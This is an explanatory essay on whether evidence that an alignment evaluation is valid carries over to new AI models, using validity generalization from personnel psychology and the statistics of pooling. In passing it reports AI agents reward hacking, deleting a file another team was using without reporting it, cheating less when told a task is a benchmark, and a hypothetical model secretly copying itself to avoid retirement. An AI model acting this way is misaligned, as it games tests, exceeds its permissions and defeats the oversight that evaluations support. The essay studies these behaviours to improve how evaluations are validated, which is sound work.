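# Whether evidence that an alignment evaluation is valid carries over to new models

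## What an alignment evaluation is and what it means to call it valid

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. For example, it may test whether the model deceives people, cheats on its tasks or evades oversight. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations run them too. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Using the results this way assumes that a model's behaviour in the test is a guide to its behaviour outside it. Researchers can check that assumption once a model has been in use for a while, by comparing its test results with its behaviour in use, but they can't yet do this for a new model.

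Suppose an evaluation predicted the behaviour of a developer's last few models reasonably well. The next model is ready, and nobody has time to check the evaluation again. Can the developer rely on the evidence from the earlier models?

Developers often face this situation. Anthropic dated its test report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement ten weeks later, on 9 November. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judged that its August argument about the risk from earlier models "largely still" applied. It acknowledged that its alignment assessment gave somewhat weaker evidence this time because its staff had used the 5.1 model less. The outside evaluator METR had ten business days of access, which it spent testing research ability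 rather than alignment.

The August argument itself drew on older models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with prior Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, experience with prior models loses much of its value as evidence about the models that matter most.

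### A test for cheating

Reward hacking is one example of what these evaluations look for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described AI systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup, without solving the assigned problem.

The AI safety company Gray Swan tests for this behaviour in agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each agent by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team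 was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

People read such numbers in more than one way. A customer might take 0.8% as a forecast of how often Astra will cheat on the customer's own work. Cawley (2026) goes further in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and treats low-stakes cheating as a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. The statement that Astra cheated in 0.8% of these runs needs little support beyond correct labelling of the runs. The customer's forecast also requires the scenarios to resemble the customer's work, and the average can mislead. An agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 also scores 0.8%, which would probably understate how often it cheats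 for a customer whose work resembles that one scenario. The inference to high stakes requires evidence that small and large temptations bring out the same tendency, which more low-stakes runs cannot provide.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, made an inference of this kind explicit. The benchmark gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with functions relevant to the evaluation. Some tasks form chains, and Thaman treated chain length as a proxy for how agents behave on longer work. Even if the benchmark counted every instance of cheating correctly, chain length could still be a poor proxy for that behavior.

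### Validity, criterion and reliability

Specialists in psychological and educational testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. By this definition, no test is valid in itself. The same scores on a mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course and a poor one for judging their teachers. A developer's report that an evaluation "worked" on its last few models is therefore incomplete unless it also states what the scores predicted and which decision they were used to make.

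The criterion is the behaviour that a score should predict. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the rate at which OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations after release as their criterion. The usual pre-release evaluations may correlate poorly with this rate, they argued, because the tests may cover too few uses, many of their prompts come from a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues still regard those evaluations as crucial for stress-testing, which aims to find rare and severe failures. Using the scores for that purpose requires a separate validity argument.

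Data from real use are not automatically a good criterion either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the deploying company's goals, but not whether it meets the user's, for instance by helping the user verify an answer.

When both the score and the criterion are numbers, researchers can correlate them, and the correlation is called the validity coefficient. The invented figures below are for a single model whose developer tested it on five kinds of task, observed it in use, and then ran the test again.

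| Kind of task | Cheating in the test (% of runs) | Cheating in real use (per 1,000 sessions) | Cheating in a repeat of the test (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleaning data | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Freeing storage | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Speeding up code | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Training small models | 10 | 4 | 10 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The first two columns of figures correlate at 0.80, which is the validity coefficient. So the kinds of task on which this model cheats more in the test are mostly the ones on which it cheats more in real use. The coefficient does not measure the level of cheating, and would still be 0.80 if the model cheated ten times as often in real use on every kind of task. Because the table covers only five kinds of task, the 95% confidence interval, roughly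 the range of true correlations compatible with the data, runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. A developer with only this table could not rule out that the test predicts nothing.

Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. In the table, the test and its repeat correlate at 0.90. A score that varies randomly between runs cannot correlate closely with anything else, so poor reliability limits validity. Good reliability does not ensure validity, because an agent that recognises a test and behaves well for that reason can get the same misleadingly good score every time. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in one environment, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

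Even reliability is hard to achieve when measuring AI models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured 15 outcomes, most of them about what models prefer, in five models with several instruments. It then tested how consistent the differences between the models were across instruments. It reported this as a generalisability coefficient, which is related to the reliability coefficient and also runs from 0 to 1. Researchers conventionally ask for 0.70 in a measurement used for research and 0.80 in one used to decide an individual case. The stricter threshold seems the relevant one here, because a decision to release a model is a decision about an individual case. The coefficients ranged from 0.000 to 0.894. Only one outcome, whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, passed 0.80, and two more passed 0.70. For four of the 15, the study could not distinguish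 differences between the models from noise.

### The same problem in personnel psychology

Employers faced a version of the developer's problem a century ago. A firm that uses a test to hire clerks wants to know whether people who score well go on to do the job well. The validity coefficient here is the correlation between employees' scores and a measure of their later performance. If a study at one firm finds a fairly high coefficient, a second firm would like to use the test without repeating the study.

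From roughly 1925 into the 1970s, the prevailing view was that evidence of a test's validity in one workplace could not be carried over to another. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) recounts this doctrine, which psychologists called situational specificity. It held that jobs that look identical differ subtly between organisations in what counts as good performance. One office may need its clerks to be fast, while another may need them to be tactful with customers. A test might predict speed but not tact, and formal job analysis would often miss the difference between the two jobs. Studies of similar tests in similar jobs did produce widely different validity coefficients. Anyone who took those differences at face value had good reason to insist on a local validation study, a new study of the test in the setting where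 the employer meant to use it. Such studies were expensive, but so was hiring people using a test that did not work in one's own firm.

In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that most of the disagreement between studies came from the studies' samples and measurements. Many samples were small, so the coefficients varied by chance. Studies also differed in how reliably they measured job performance and in how widely the employees' scores ranged. Schmidt and Hunter called these distortions artifacts. They hypothesised that the variation between settings might vanish if researchers could control or correct for every artifact. Validity generalization is the name for both the inference that a test's validity carries over to a setting nobody has studied and the statistical method behind that inference. The method pools many studies and estimates how much of their disagreement the artifacts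 explain.

DeGeest and Schmidt illustrate the idea with 16 studies of a clerical test in different organisations. The samples ranged from 30 to 323 people and the coefficients from 0.02 to 0.39, with a mean of 0.20. Sampling error accounted for 98% of the variation in the coefficients. If the true correlation is 0.20 everywhere, a study of 30 people has a standard error of about 0.18, so a result of 0.02 or 0.38 is not unusual. Only half of the coefficients were statistically significant, which might have led a reader to conclude wrongly that the test worked in some organisations and failed in others. After correction for both sampling and measurement error, the mean rose to 0.32 and the standard deviation between settings fell to 0.01.

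An example chosen by a proponent cannot settle the dispute. A better test is whether repeated studies in one unchanged setting agree, as they should if the setting determines a test's validity. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) cites two investigations in which they did not. Coefficients from the same setting varied about as much as coefficients from different settings usually do, and sampling error explained all of the variation. This result weakens the case for situational specificity. It weakens the case for the doctrine's remedy, a small local study, even more, because such a study estimates local validity poorly.

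By 1993 psychologists widely accepted that the validity of cognitive tests carries over to new employers. Fewer accepted the stronger hypothesis that validity does not really differ between settings. Most of the pooled analyses had left some variation unexplained, and some psychologists thought it reflected true but limited differences between situations. Schmidt is an author of both accounts, so they describe situational specificity largely as its chief opponent saw it. Still, it was reasonable to suspect some real differences. These mattered less to employers than to theorists, because an employer mainly needs to know that a test will be of some use, and small differences between firms do not threaten that.

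### From employers to models

In the comparison with AI, the settings where psychologists had already studied a test correspond to the reference models, the earlier models on which researchers have validated an evaluation. The new employer corresponds to the successor, the new model to which a developer wants to apply that evidence. A local validation study corresponds to a validation study on the successor. The employees, whose scores and performance produced each coefficient, correspond to the kinds of task or behaviour on which researchers can compare one model's test results with its later conduct.

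Because of that last correspondence, the comparison needs a separate coefficient for each reference model, like the 0.80 in the table. A developer could instead plot one point per model and correlate scores with outcomes across all its models. This would usefully show whether the evaluation ranks models correctly, but six reference models would then give only one coefficient, based on six points, rather than several that could be pooled.

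Both of the old positions can be applied to alignment evaluations. A proponent of situational specificity would point out that each model comes from its own training, so an evaluation that caught one model cheating may miss the form cheating takes in the next, and only a study of the successor would do. Following Schmidt and Hunter, one could reply that validation studies on earlier models may disagree mostly by chance, and that a hurried study of the successor, with a few days of access and a handful of tasks, could easily be a worse guide than the pooled results of earlier studies. An evaluator can't assume that either argument carries over just because the vocabulary does, and has to test where the analogy holds at each later step, from wording the claim to choosing how much new validation to do.

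## Stating the claim and choosing what it must predict

A developer who says only that an evaluation "is valid" has made a claim that no later result could contradict. If the next model misbehaves more often than its score suggested, the developer can answer that the evaluation is only meant to compare models. If the comparison is wrong too, the developer can answer that the evaluation still turns up useful examples. A testable claim specifies the behaviour, the models, the setting in which people will use them, the outcome data that will be used to test it and how large an error would refute it. A developer could predict, for example, that "in its first 100,000 conversations with the public, the new model will make false statements about its use of tools less often than its predecessor did, with the same grader labelling both." (A grader is a model or person that labels outputs as misbehaviour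 or not.) The developer should write the claim down before seeing the outcome, because almost any results will fit some version of "the evaluation worked".

### Four claims and the evidence they need

Developers use alignment evaluations to support claims of roughly four strengths. The weakest is that the evaluation ranks models correctly. A developer may also claim that it predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common in the next model, or how common the behaviour will be. The strongest claim is that a rare and severe behaviour is absent.

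A ranking claim requires scores and outcomes for the same models, and for a fair number of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correlation across a few models can mislead. It compares several safety benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe, and AgentHarm, in which the model gets the chance to carry out harmful tasks itself. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer that correlates scores with outcomes across its own last seven models could be misled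 in the same way.

A model's safety ranking can also depend on its capability. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the best safety score on AgentHarm. The benchmark counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so the model's low capability may explain part of its score. If so, a more capable successor that was equally willing to do harm would score worse.

Predicting direction is harder than ranking because a successor is often close to its predecessor, and the evaluation has to put those two in the right order. Suppose a developer has released six models, each of which misbehaved more than the one before, and the evaluation orders them, from least to most misbehaviour, as second, first, fourth, third, sixth, fifth. The rank correlation is high, at 0.83, but the evaluation would have wrongly predicted an improvement at three of the five later releases. The evidence for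 a direction claim is therefore a record of the predicted and actual change in each behaviour across past releases. The developer also has to decide how large a change must be to count, since rates vary slightly by chance. Williams and colleagues counted changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

To predict a rate, an evaluation needs test situations that resemble real use and occur in similar proportions. A test full of unusually strong temptations to cheat might rank models well and still overstate how often any of them will do it. A developer can try to convert such scores into rates by fitting the relation between the two on earlier models, but then the claim depends on that relation holding for the next model.

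Claims that a behaviour is absent raise a different problem. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which can be close to 1 even when the behaviour is real. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which software tools failed at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, no failures occurred in any of the 90 test cells. Each cell had 50 trials, so even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a cell had a 95% chance of containing no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% does not establish that the count was exactly zero unless the report also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule.

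Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result is strong evidence against fairly common misbehaviour but weak evidence against rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them cleanly. But 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by 0.77, which is a small change. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 30 million clean conversations.

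In Kaur's analysis, the value of a clean result depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to the test, so a more discriminating test can help as well as a larger sample. Suppose skilled attackers can bring out a behaviour in 90% of attempts on unsafe models and in 10% of attempts on acceptably safe ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Those percentages are illustrative, and a developer could estimate the real ones only by trying the attack on models already known to have the behaviour. The usual validity coefficient can't replace that check, because it can't be calculated if none of the reference models ever showed the behaviour and the outcome is zero for all of them.

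### What the correlation runs across

Hiring studies correlate test scores with job performance across people who do the same job, and employers then use the test to choose between people, so the study and the decision use the same unit. With AI models, a researcher can correlate scores with outcomes across models, across behaviours within one model, or across individual samples such as conversations. These correlations measure different relationships, and scores that correlate strongly with outcomes for one unit may not correlate at all for another.

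The table below uses invented numbers to show how. Each cell gives the rate an evaluation predicted for a model, then the rate the model's developer later observed, both per 100,000 conversations.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating its confidence | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,500 → 1,500 | 2,000 → 1,000 |
| False claims about using tools | 50 → 100 | 75 → 75 | 100 → 50 |
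| Deleting files without permission | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 2 |

Researchers usually compare such rates on a log scale so that the most common behaviour does not dominate the others. On that scale, the nine forecasts and the nine observed rates correlate at 0.98, and no forecast is wrong by more than a factor of two. Yet for every behaviour, the evaluation ranks the three models in reverse order. The correlation is high because all three models overstate their confidence hundreds of times more often than they delete files, which the developer probably knew already. Guessing 1,500, 75 and 3 for every model, without any testing, would do better, with a correlation of 0.99 and no error larger than a factor of 1.5.

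The table also complicates the analogy with personnel psychology. That analogy calls for a separate coefficient for each reference model, calculated across behaviours or kinds of task, and in the table this coefficient is 1.00 for all three models. A developer could reasonably use it to predict which behaviours will be most common in the successor, and so where to concentrate monitoring. But it doesn't show whether the successor will behave better than its predecessor. To find that out, the developer has to compare models within each behaviour, or correlate the forecast changes with the observed ones, and also check that the evaluation predicts better than assuming no change. The table also shows that forecasts accurate to within a factor of two can get the direction of every change wrong when the real differences between models are no larger than that.

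Williams and colleagues reported a log-scale correlation of 0.91 over 60 pairs (20 behaviours in each of three releases). Their data have the same structure as the table, so the correlation alone could not show whether their forecasts distinguished one release from another. They tested direction separately.

Correlations across samples can lead to a different mistake, which is to treat many samples from one model as if they were evidence from many models. If a developer compares a model's responses to 10,000 test prompts with its responses to 10,000 similar requests from users, the correlation coefficient may be very precise, but only for that model. In judging whether the evidence carries over to a successor, the 10,000 samples still count as a single reference model.

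Correlations across models are further complicated because models come in families. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one behaviour mostly did well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Only self-preservation loaded negatively on it. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict behaviours nobody has tested. Such a score would be very useful for a new model, but the pattern may largely reflect differences between developers that invest heavily in alignment training and developers that don't. In that case it would be a poor guide to differences between two releases from the same developer. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability, and Wang and colleagues found that the correlation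 between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others. A developer's own series of models is therefore more relevant evidence than the whole field, though it contains far fewer models.

### A new model and new work

When an employer borrows a validity study from another firm, the job may be somewhat different, but the ones taking the test are still people. A successor model is a new kind of test-taker, and its users soon give it different work too.

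Suppose a model cheats on 1% of short tasks and 5% of long ones, and a tenth of its tasks are long. Its overall rate is 1.4%. Its successor cheats less on both, at 0.8% and 4%, but is more capable, so users give it long tasks half the time. Its overall rate is therefore 2.4%. An evaluation with a fixed set of tasks would correctly show that the model had improved, but a developer who read the result as a forecast would wrongly expect less cheating overall. A direction claim therefore has to state whether it concerns the same tasks or the tasks the model will actually receive. The developer can only fully separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new tasks after release, by running the old model on the successor's tasks. Williams and colleagues similarly limit their forecasts to the conversations they sampled, and note that the forecasts may not hold after a sudden change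 in what a model can do.

The May 2026 position paper *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, argues that behaviour in use depends on the model, its scaffolding (the prompts, memory, tools and interface around it) and its context, which includes the users and whoever oversees the system. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot determine that behaviour unless the scaffolding and context are fixed or make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, its behaviour over an interaction, and a whole system deployed in an organisation. They ask developers to say which of these their evidence concerns, and to replace "model M is aligned" with a statement of how M scored, on what test, with which scaffolding and in which context.

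To support the argument, two trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction. None scored whether a model's output helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. The finding is limited in scope because the 16 include general knowledge and reasoning tests such as MMLU-Pro and leave out most of the tests of cheating and scheming that developers now rely on.

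The paper's experiment bears more directly on ranking. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts (standing instructions that users normally don't see). Coders who did not know which prompt was in use scored each of the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the answer helped the user verify it. On questions that left out important details, the averages with a plain prompt were 1.25 for Llama, 0.42 for Claude and 0.33 for GPT-4o. With a prompt that asked for verification aids, Claude rose to 2.00 and overtook Llama, which fell to 0.50, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, and the second prompt explicitly requested the behaviour being scored, so the reversal may reflect instruction-following as much as alignment. It still shows that a ranking claim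 should specify the scaffolding.

### From answers to actions

Some evaluations describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (March 2026) argue that we can learn little from the answers about agents built on the same model. Judging an agent's safety from them requires assuming that the answers generalise to the model's behaviour once it has a scaffold, and that behaviour in some real situations generalises to others. The paper mainly disputes the first assumption.

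The argument starts from four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent. An agent receives a long stream of untidy information instead of a short description, composes its own actions instead of picking from a list, and responds to feedback over many steps. Its scaffold also changes how it reasons, for example by prompting it to plan. In one illustration, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. A real agent in that position would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email about tomorrow's switch to a new model version, with no mention of retiring the old one. It would have to notice the threat and think of copying itself without being prompted.

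Their empirical evidence includes AgentHarm's finding that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when given tools. They also point out that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different predictions of what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

This evidence counts most against claims about rates. If agents are generally more willing to do harm than chat models, a questionnaire will understate the danger, but it might still rank models correctly if access to tools raises each model's willingness by a similar amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary, that the question remains open, and that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. Their case still seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone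 who uses questionnaire scores to forecast what agents will do.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested one version of the inference from a model's answers to its actions. They asked five models to choose between 72 entities, two at a time, and ranked the entities by each model's choices. In separate queries, they asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings predicted this advice, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Every model also refused to give advice more often when the entities were ones it had ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

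The researchers then asked whether models work harder for the entities they prefer. They gave the models thousands of yes-or-no reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they used only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

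The correlation between the preference test and behaviour weakened as the behaviour became less like the test, so a study of donation advice alone would have made the test look like an excellent predictor of behaviour. Asking a model which entity it prefers is very close to asking which one deserves a donation, and the advice prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to draw on its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* shows the same danger with a different measure. Its rankings predicted held-out choices in seven models with 94.4% accuracy, but those were more choices of the same kind, and according to the paper's subtitle, there was a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

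On the reading questions, a developer whose only reference models were the two that favoured their preferred entities would have predicted the wrong sign for the model that favoured the entities it preferred less. Each of these correlations is computed across entities within a single model, so even the highest does not show that the preference test can rank models.

### Choosing the outcome

For claims about direction and rates, the most natural criterion is traffic from real use, labelled by a grader. It shows what users ask and how often, but rarely covers all use. The main study by Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's API, its coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models. A model could cheat much more in those settings without affecting the observed rate. Graders also make mistakes,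 and if the same grader labels both the test and the traffic, any form of deception it can't detect will be missing from both sets of labels.

Incident reports cover harm that somebody noticed, including harm too rare to show up in a sample of traffic. Petrova and Burden cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. This count is not adjusted for usage, so the rise could come from worse models, more users or more diligent reporting. It also doesn't separate misalignment from ordinary error. For example, they mention an Air Canada chatbot that misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares, which may have been a simple mistake. Incident reports also miss successful deception, because nobody notices it. Petrova and Burden have not yet compared their own scores with incidents and user complaints, which they leave to future work, so their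 general factor does not yet have an outside criterion.

Expert investigators can look into why a model did something, which neither a count of incidents nor a grader's label can settle. For example, Petrova and Burden found that their AI grader and human raters gave similar scores but seldom identified the same failings as the reason for them. However, investigation is slow, and people tend to investigate cases that already look suspicious. The results can show that a behaviour exists and help explain it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it occurs.

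When researchers plant a behaviour by training a model to misbehave, they know in advance what an evaluation should find. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing evaluations on such models as a minimum check, because an evaluation that can't catch a known fault gives little reason to trust it on a model whose faults are unknown. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since misbehaviour that arises by accident in training may look quite different from planted misbehaviour. But researchers can use planted behaviours to estimate how often an evaluation finds a behaviour that is really there, which is the evidence most needed to support a claim that a model lacks that behaviour.

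A developer may well need different criteria for different claims, but should use the same criterion for a given claim across all the reference models. If the developer judged one model by graded traffic and the next by incident reports, the two validity coefficients could differ even if the evaluation worked equally well on both models.

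## Pooling validity evidence from earlier models

A developer who applies the same criterion to every reference model gets one validity coefficient per model, and the coefficients will differ. Schmidt and Hunter's procedure estimates how much they would differ by chance alone and treats only the remaining variation as real.

### The procedure, step by step

In an invented example, a developer uses an evaluation to forecast the rates of 40 behaviours in each of five reference models, and later observes the rates in real use. The validity coefficients for the five models are 0.62, 0.48, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.41. At face value, the evaluation worked about twice as well on the first model as on the fourth.

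In the table, *r* is the coefficient for one model, *N* is the number of behaviours used to calculate it (the average, if this number differs between models), and *r̄* is the mean coefficient.

| Step | Formula | Result for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean validity, weighted by sample size | *r̄* = Σ(*N* × *r*) / Σ*N* | 0.472 |
| Observed variance | Σ[*N* × (*r* − *r̄*)²] / Σ*N* | 0.0123 |
| Variance expected from sampling error | (1 − *r̄*²)² / (*N* − 1) | 0.0155 |
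| Residual standard deviation | √(observed − expected variance), or 0 if the difference is negative | 0 |
| 90% credibility value | *r̄* − 1.28 × residual standard deviation | 0.472 |
| Share of variance explained | expected / observed variance | 126% |

If the true validity were 0.472 for every model, coefficients calculated over 40 behaviours would still have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so results of 0.62 and 0.30 would not be unusual. The five coefficients vary slightly less than we would expect from chance alone, so the residual standard deviation is zero. The credibility value is the mean minus 1.28 residual standard deviations. An estimated 90% of settings have a validity above this value, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above that point. With no residual spread, the credibility value equals the mean.

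Artifacts rarely explain all of the variance in real data. Under Schmidt and Hunter's rule of thumb, if they explain at least 75%, the analyst attributes the rest to artifacts that nobody can correct for, such as copying errors in old studies. The full procedure also corrects for unreliable measurement and range restriction, which can change both the mean and the spread.

The formula for sampling variance requires the true correlation, which is unknown. Early analyses used each study's own coefficient instead. In 1993 Schmidt and colleagues recommended using the mean coefficient across studies, because the errors from using individual coefficients don't cancel out. If the true correlation is 0.20, using a study's own coefficient understates its sampling variance by 23% when that coefficient is 0.40 by chance, but overstates it by only 9% when the coefficient is zero.

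### Useful everywhere, or the same everywhere

People often confuse two conclusions that an analyst can draw from these calculations. Concluding that validity is positive for nearly all models requires a credibility value comfortably above zero, while concluding that validity does not vary requires a residual standard deviation near zero. For example, an evaluation with a mean validity of 0.47 and a residual standard deviation of 0.15 has a credibility value of 0.28, so it would be of some use for at least nine models in ten, even though its validity varies a good deal. An evaluation whose validity is exactly 0.05 on every model has no variation in validity but is nearly worthless.

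Murphy (2000), in *Impact of Assessments of Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*, distinguishes tests of the two conclusions and outlines why it is difficult to show that validity is constant. Outside personnel psychology, *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) pooled correlations between automatic measurements of speech and the severity of a speech disorder across eight collections of recordings. The correlations pointed in the same direction in all eight, but sampling error could not explain 87% to 92% of the variation in their size. For two of the measurements, the study could not rule out a correlation in the opposite direction in a new collection.

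Evidence from hiring supports the claim that tests remain useful across settings better than the claim that their validity is constant. Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed 32 sets of validity coefficients for clerical tests. On average, artifacts explained 82% of the variance in the coefficients, and the standard deviation of true validity was 0.106. They argued that the remaining variation probably came from artifacts too, partly because the usual formula underestimates sampling error when employers hire only people with high test scores. In studies of 60 people with a true correlation of 0.40, this underestimate alone could produce an apparent standard deviation of about 0.09 in true validity.

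That is a reasonable argument about the average, but it doesn't fit every set. For typing, dictation and similar practical tests, artifacts explained only 33% of the variance, and the estimated standard deviation was 0.32. With that standard deviation, the credibility value would be positive only if the mean were above 0.41. A developer should therefore be reluctant to assume that a new evaluation behaves like the average test in this literature.

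The conclusion the developer needs depends on what the evaluation is for. A validity coefficient that is positive nearly everywhere may be enough to decide which behaviours to monitor first in a successor model. Even a constant coefficient would not be enough to forecast how often the successor will misbehave, because the coefficient does not measure the overall level of misbehaviour.

### The dispute over the "myth of generalizability"

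A dispute from 2017 centres on the same distinction. In *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017) examined 741 sets of pooled correlations from 24 articles on seven topics, including cognitive ability tests and job interviews. They recorded how narrowly each set defined its subject. For example, one set might pool every study of interviews, and another only studies of one kind of interview for one kind of job.

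Correlations within a set disagreed less when the set was narrower. Residual variance fell by 73.1% on average, which suggests that much of it reflected real differences between situations. But the pooled results usually became precise only when the sets were so narrow that it was doubtful whether the results could still be called general. Narrow sets also contained fewer studies, so their means and variances were less certain. Only 4.6% of the 741 sets met the standards that Tett and colleagues considered rigorous enough to claim generalizability.

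Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization* that the critics had misunderstood the claim. They argued that validity generalization applies to the whole distribution of validities and does not assert that the mean holds in every situation. The test is whether most or all of that distribution is positive and useful. They offered practitioners the credibility value as a statistical "worst case". By this reasoning, an evaluation can be worth using on a new model even if it fails a demanding standard of precision.

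The reply seems right about what most users need, and it makes the 4.6% figure less damaging than it looks. But narrow sets with few studies remain a problem, because a credibility value depends on the residual standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a handful of settings. A developer faces the same trade-off when choosing between pooling every company's models and pooling only its own.

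### Five models are very few

In the invented example, the observed variance was so small that the procedure estimated no real variation. But if the true validities had a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected variance of the observed coefficients would be about 0.038, with 0.0155 from sampling error and 0.0225 from real differences. With only five models, an observed variance of 0.0123 or less would still occur about one time in five, and the 75% rule would wrongly dismiss the real variation about 39% of the time.

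So the result is compatible with constant validity but provides little evidence for it. James, Demaree and Mulaik objected to validity generalization in 1986 on the grounds that a small variance does not prove that validity is constant, even though constant validity would produce a small variance.

With 40 behaviours per model, the developer would need about two dozen reference models to cut the 39% error rate to 5%. Alternatively, it could keep the five models and measure about 200 distinct behaviours in each, which would reduce the rate to roughly 6%. Repeating each of the 40 tests five times would not achieve the same reduction, because it would only measure the same 40 behaviours more accurately.

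In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), with 20 tasks run 20 times each, treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the test score, when the correct figure was 0.073. In the five-model example, the same mistake would reverse the conclusion above. If the developer ran each of the 40 tests ten times and entered 400 as *N*, the expected sampling variance would drop to 0.0015, and the procedure would attribute most of the disagreement between models to real differences.

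Small pools can also give absurd results. One of the clerical sets that Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed had only seven coefficients, from 289 people, and artifacts "explained" 377% of its variance. They call the cause second-order sampling error. The formula predicts how much coefficients will vary on average, but a particular small set can vary much more or much less. In 1987 Spector and Levine found in simulations that the ratio of predicted to observed variance averaged more than 1 (1.25 with ten studies of 75 people), and concluded that the sampling formula was wrong. Callender and Osburn showed the following year that the formula was accurate. The coefficients in a small set sometimes agree closely by chance, and dividing by a tiny observed variance produces enormous ratios that pull up the average. The 126% in the five-model example is therefore not unusual for such a small set.

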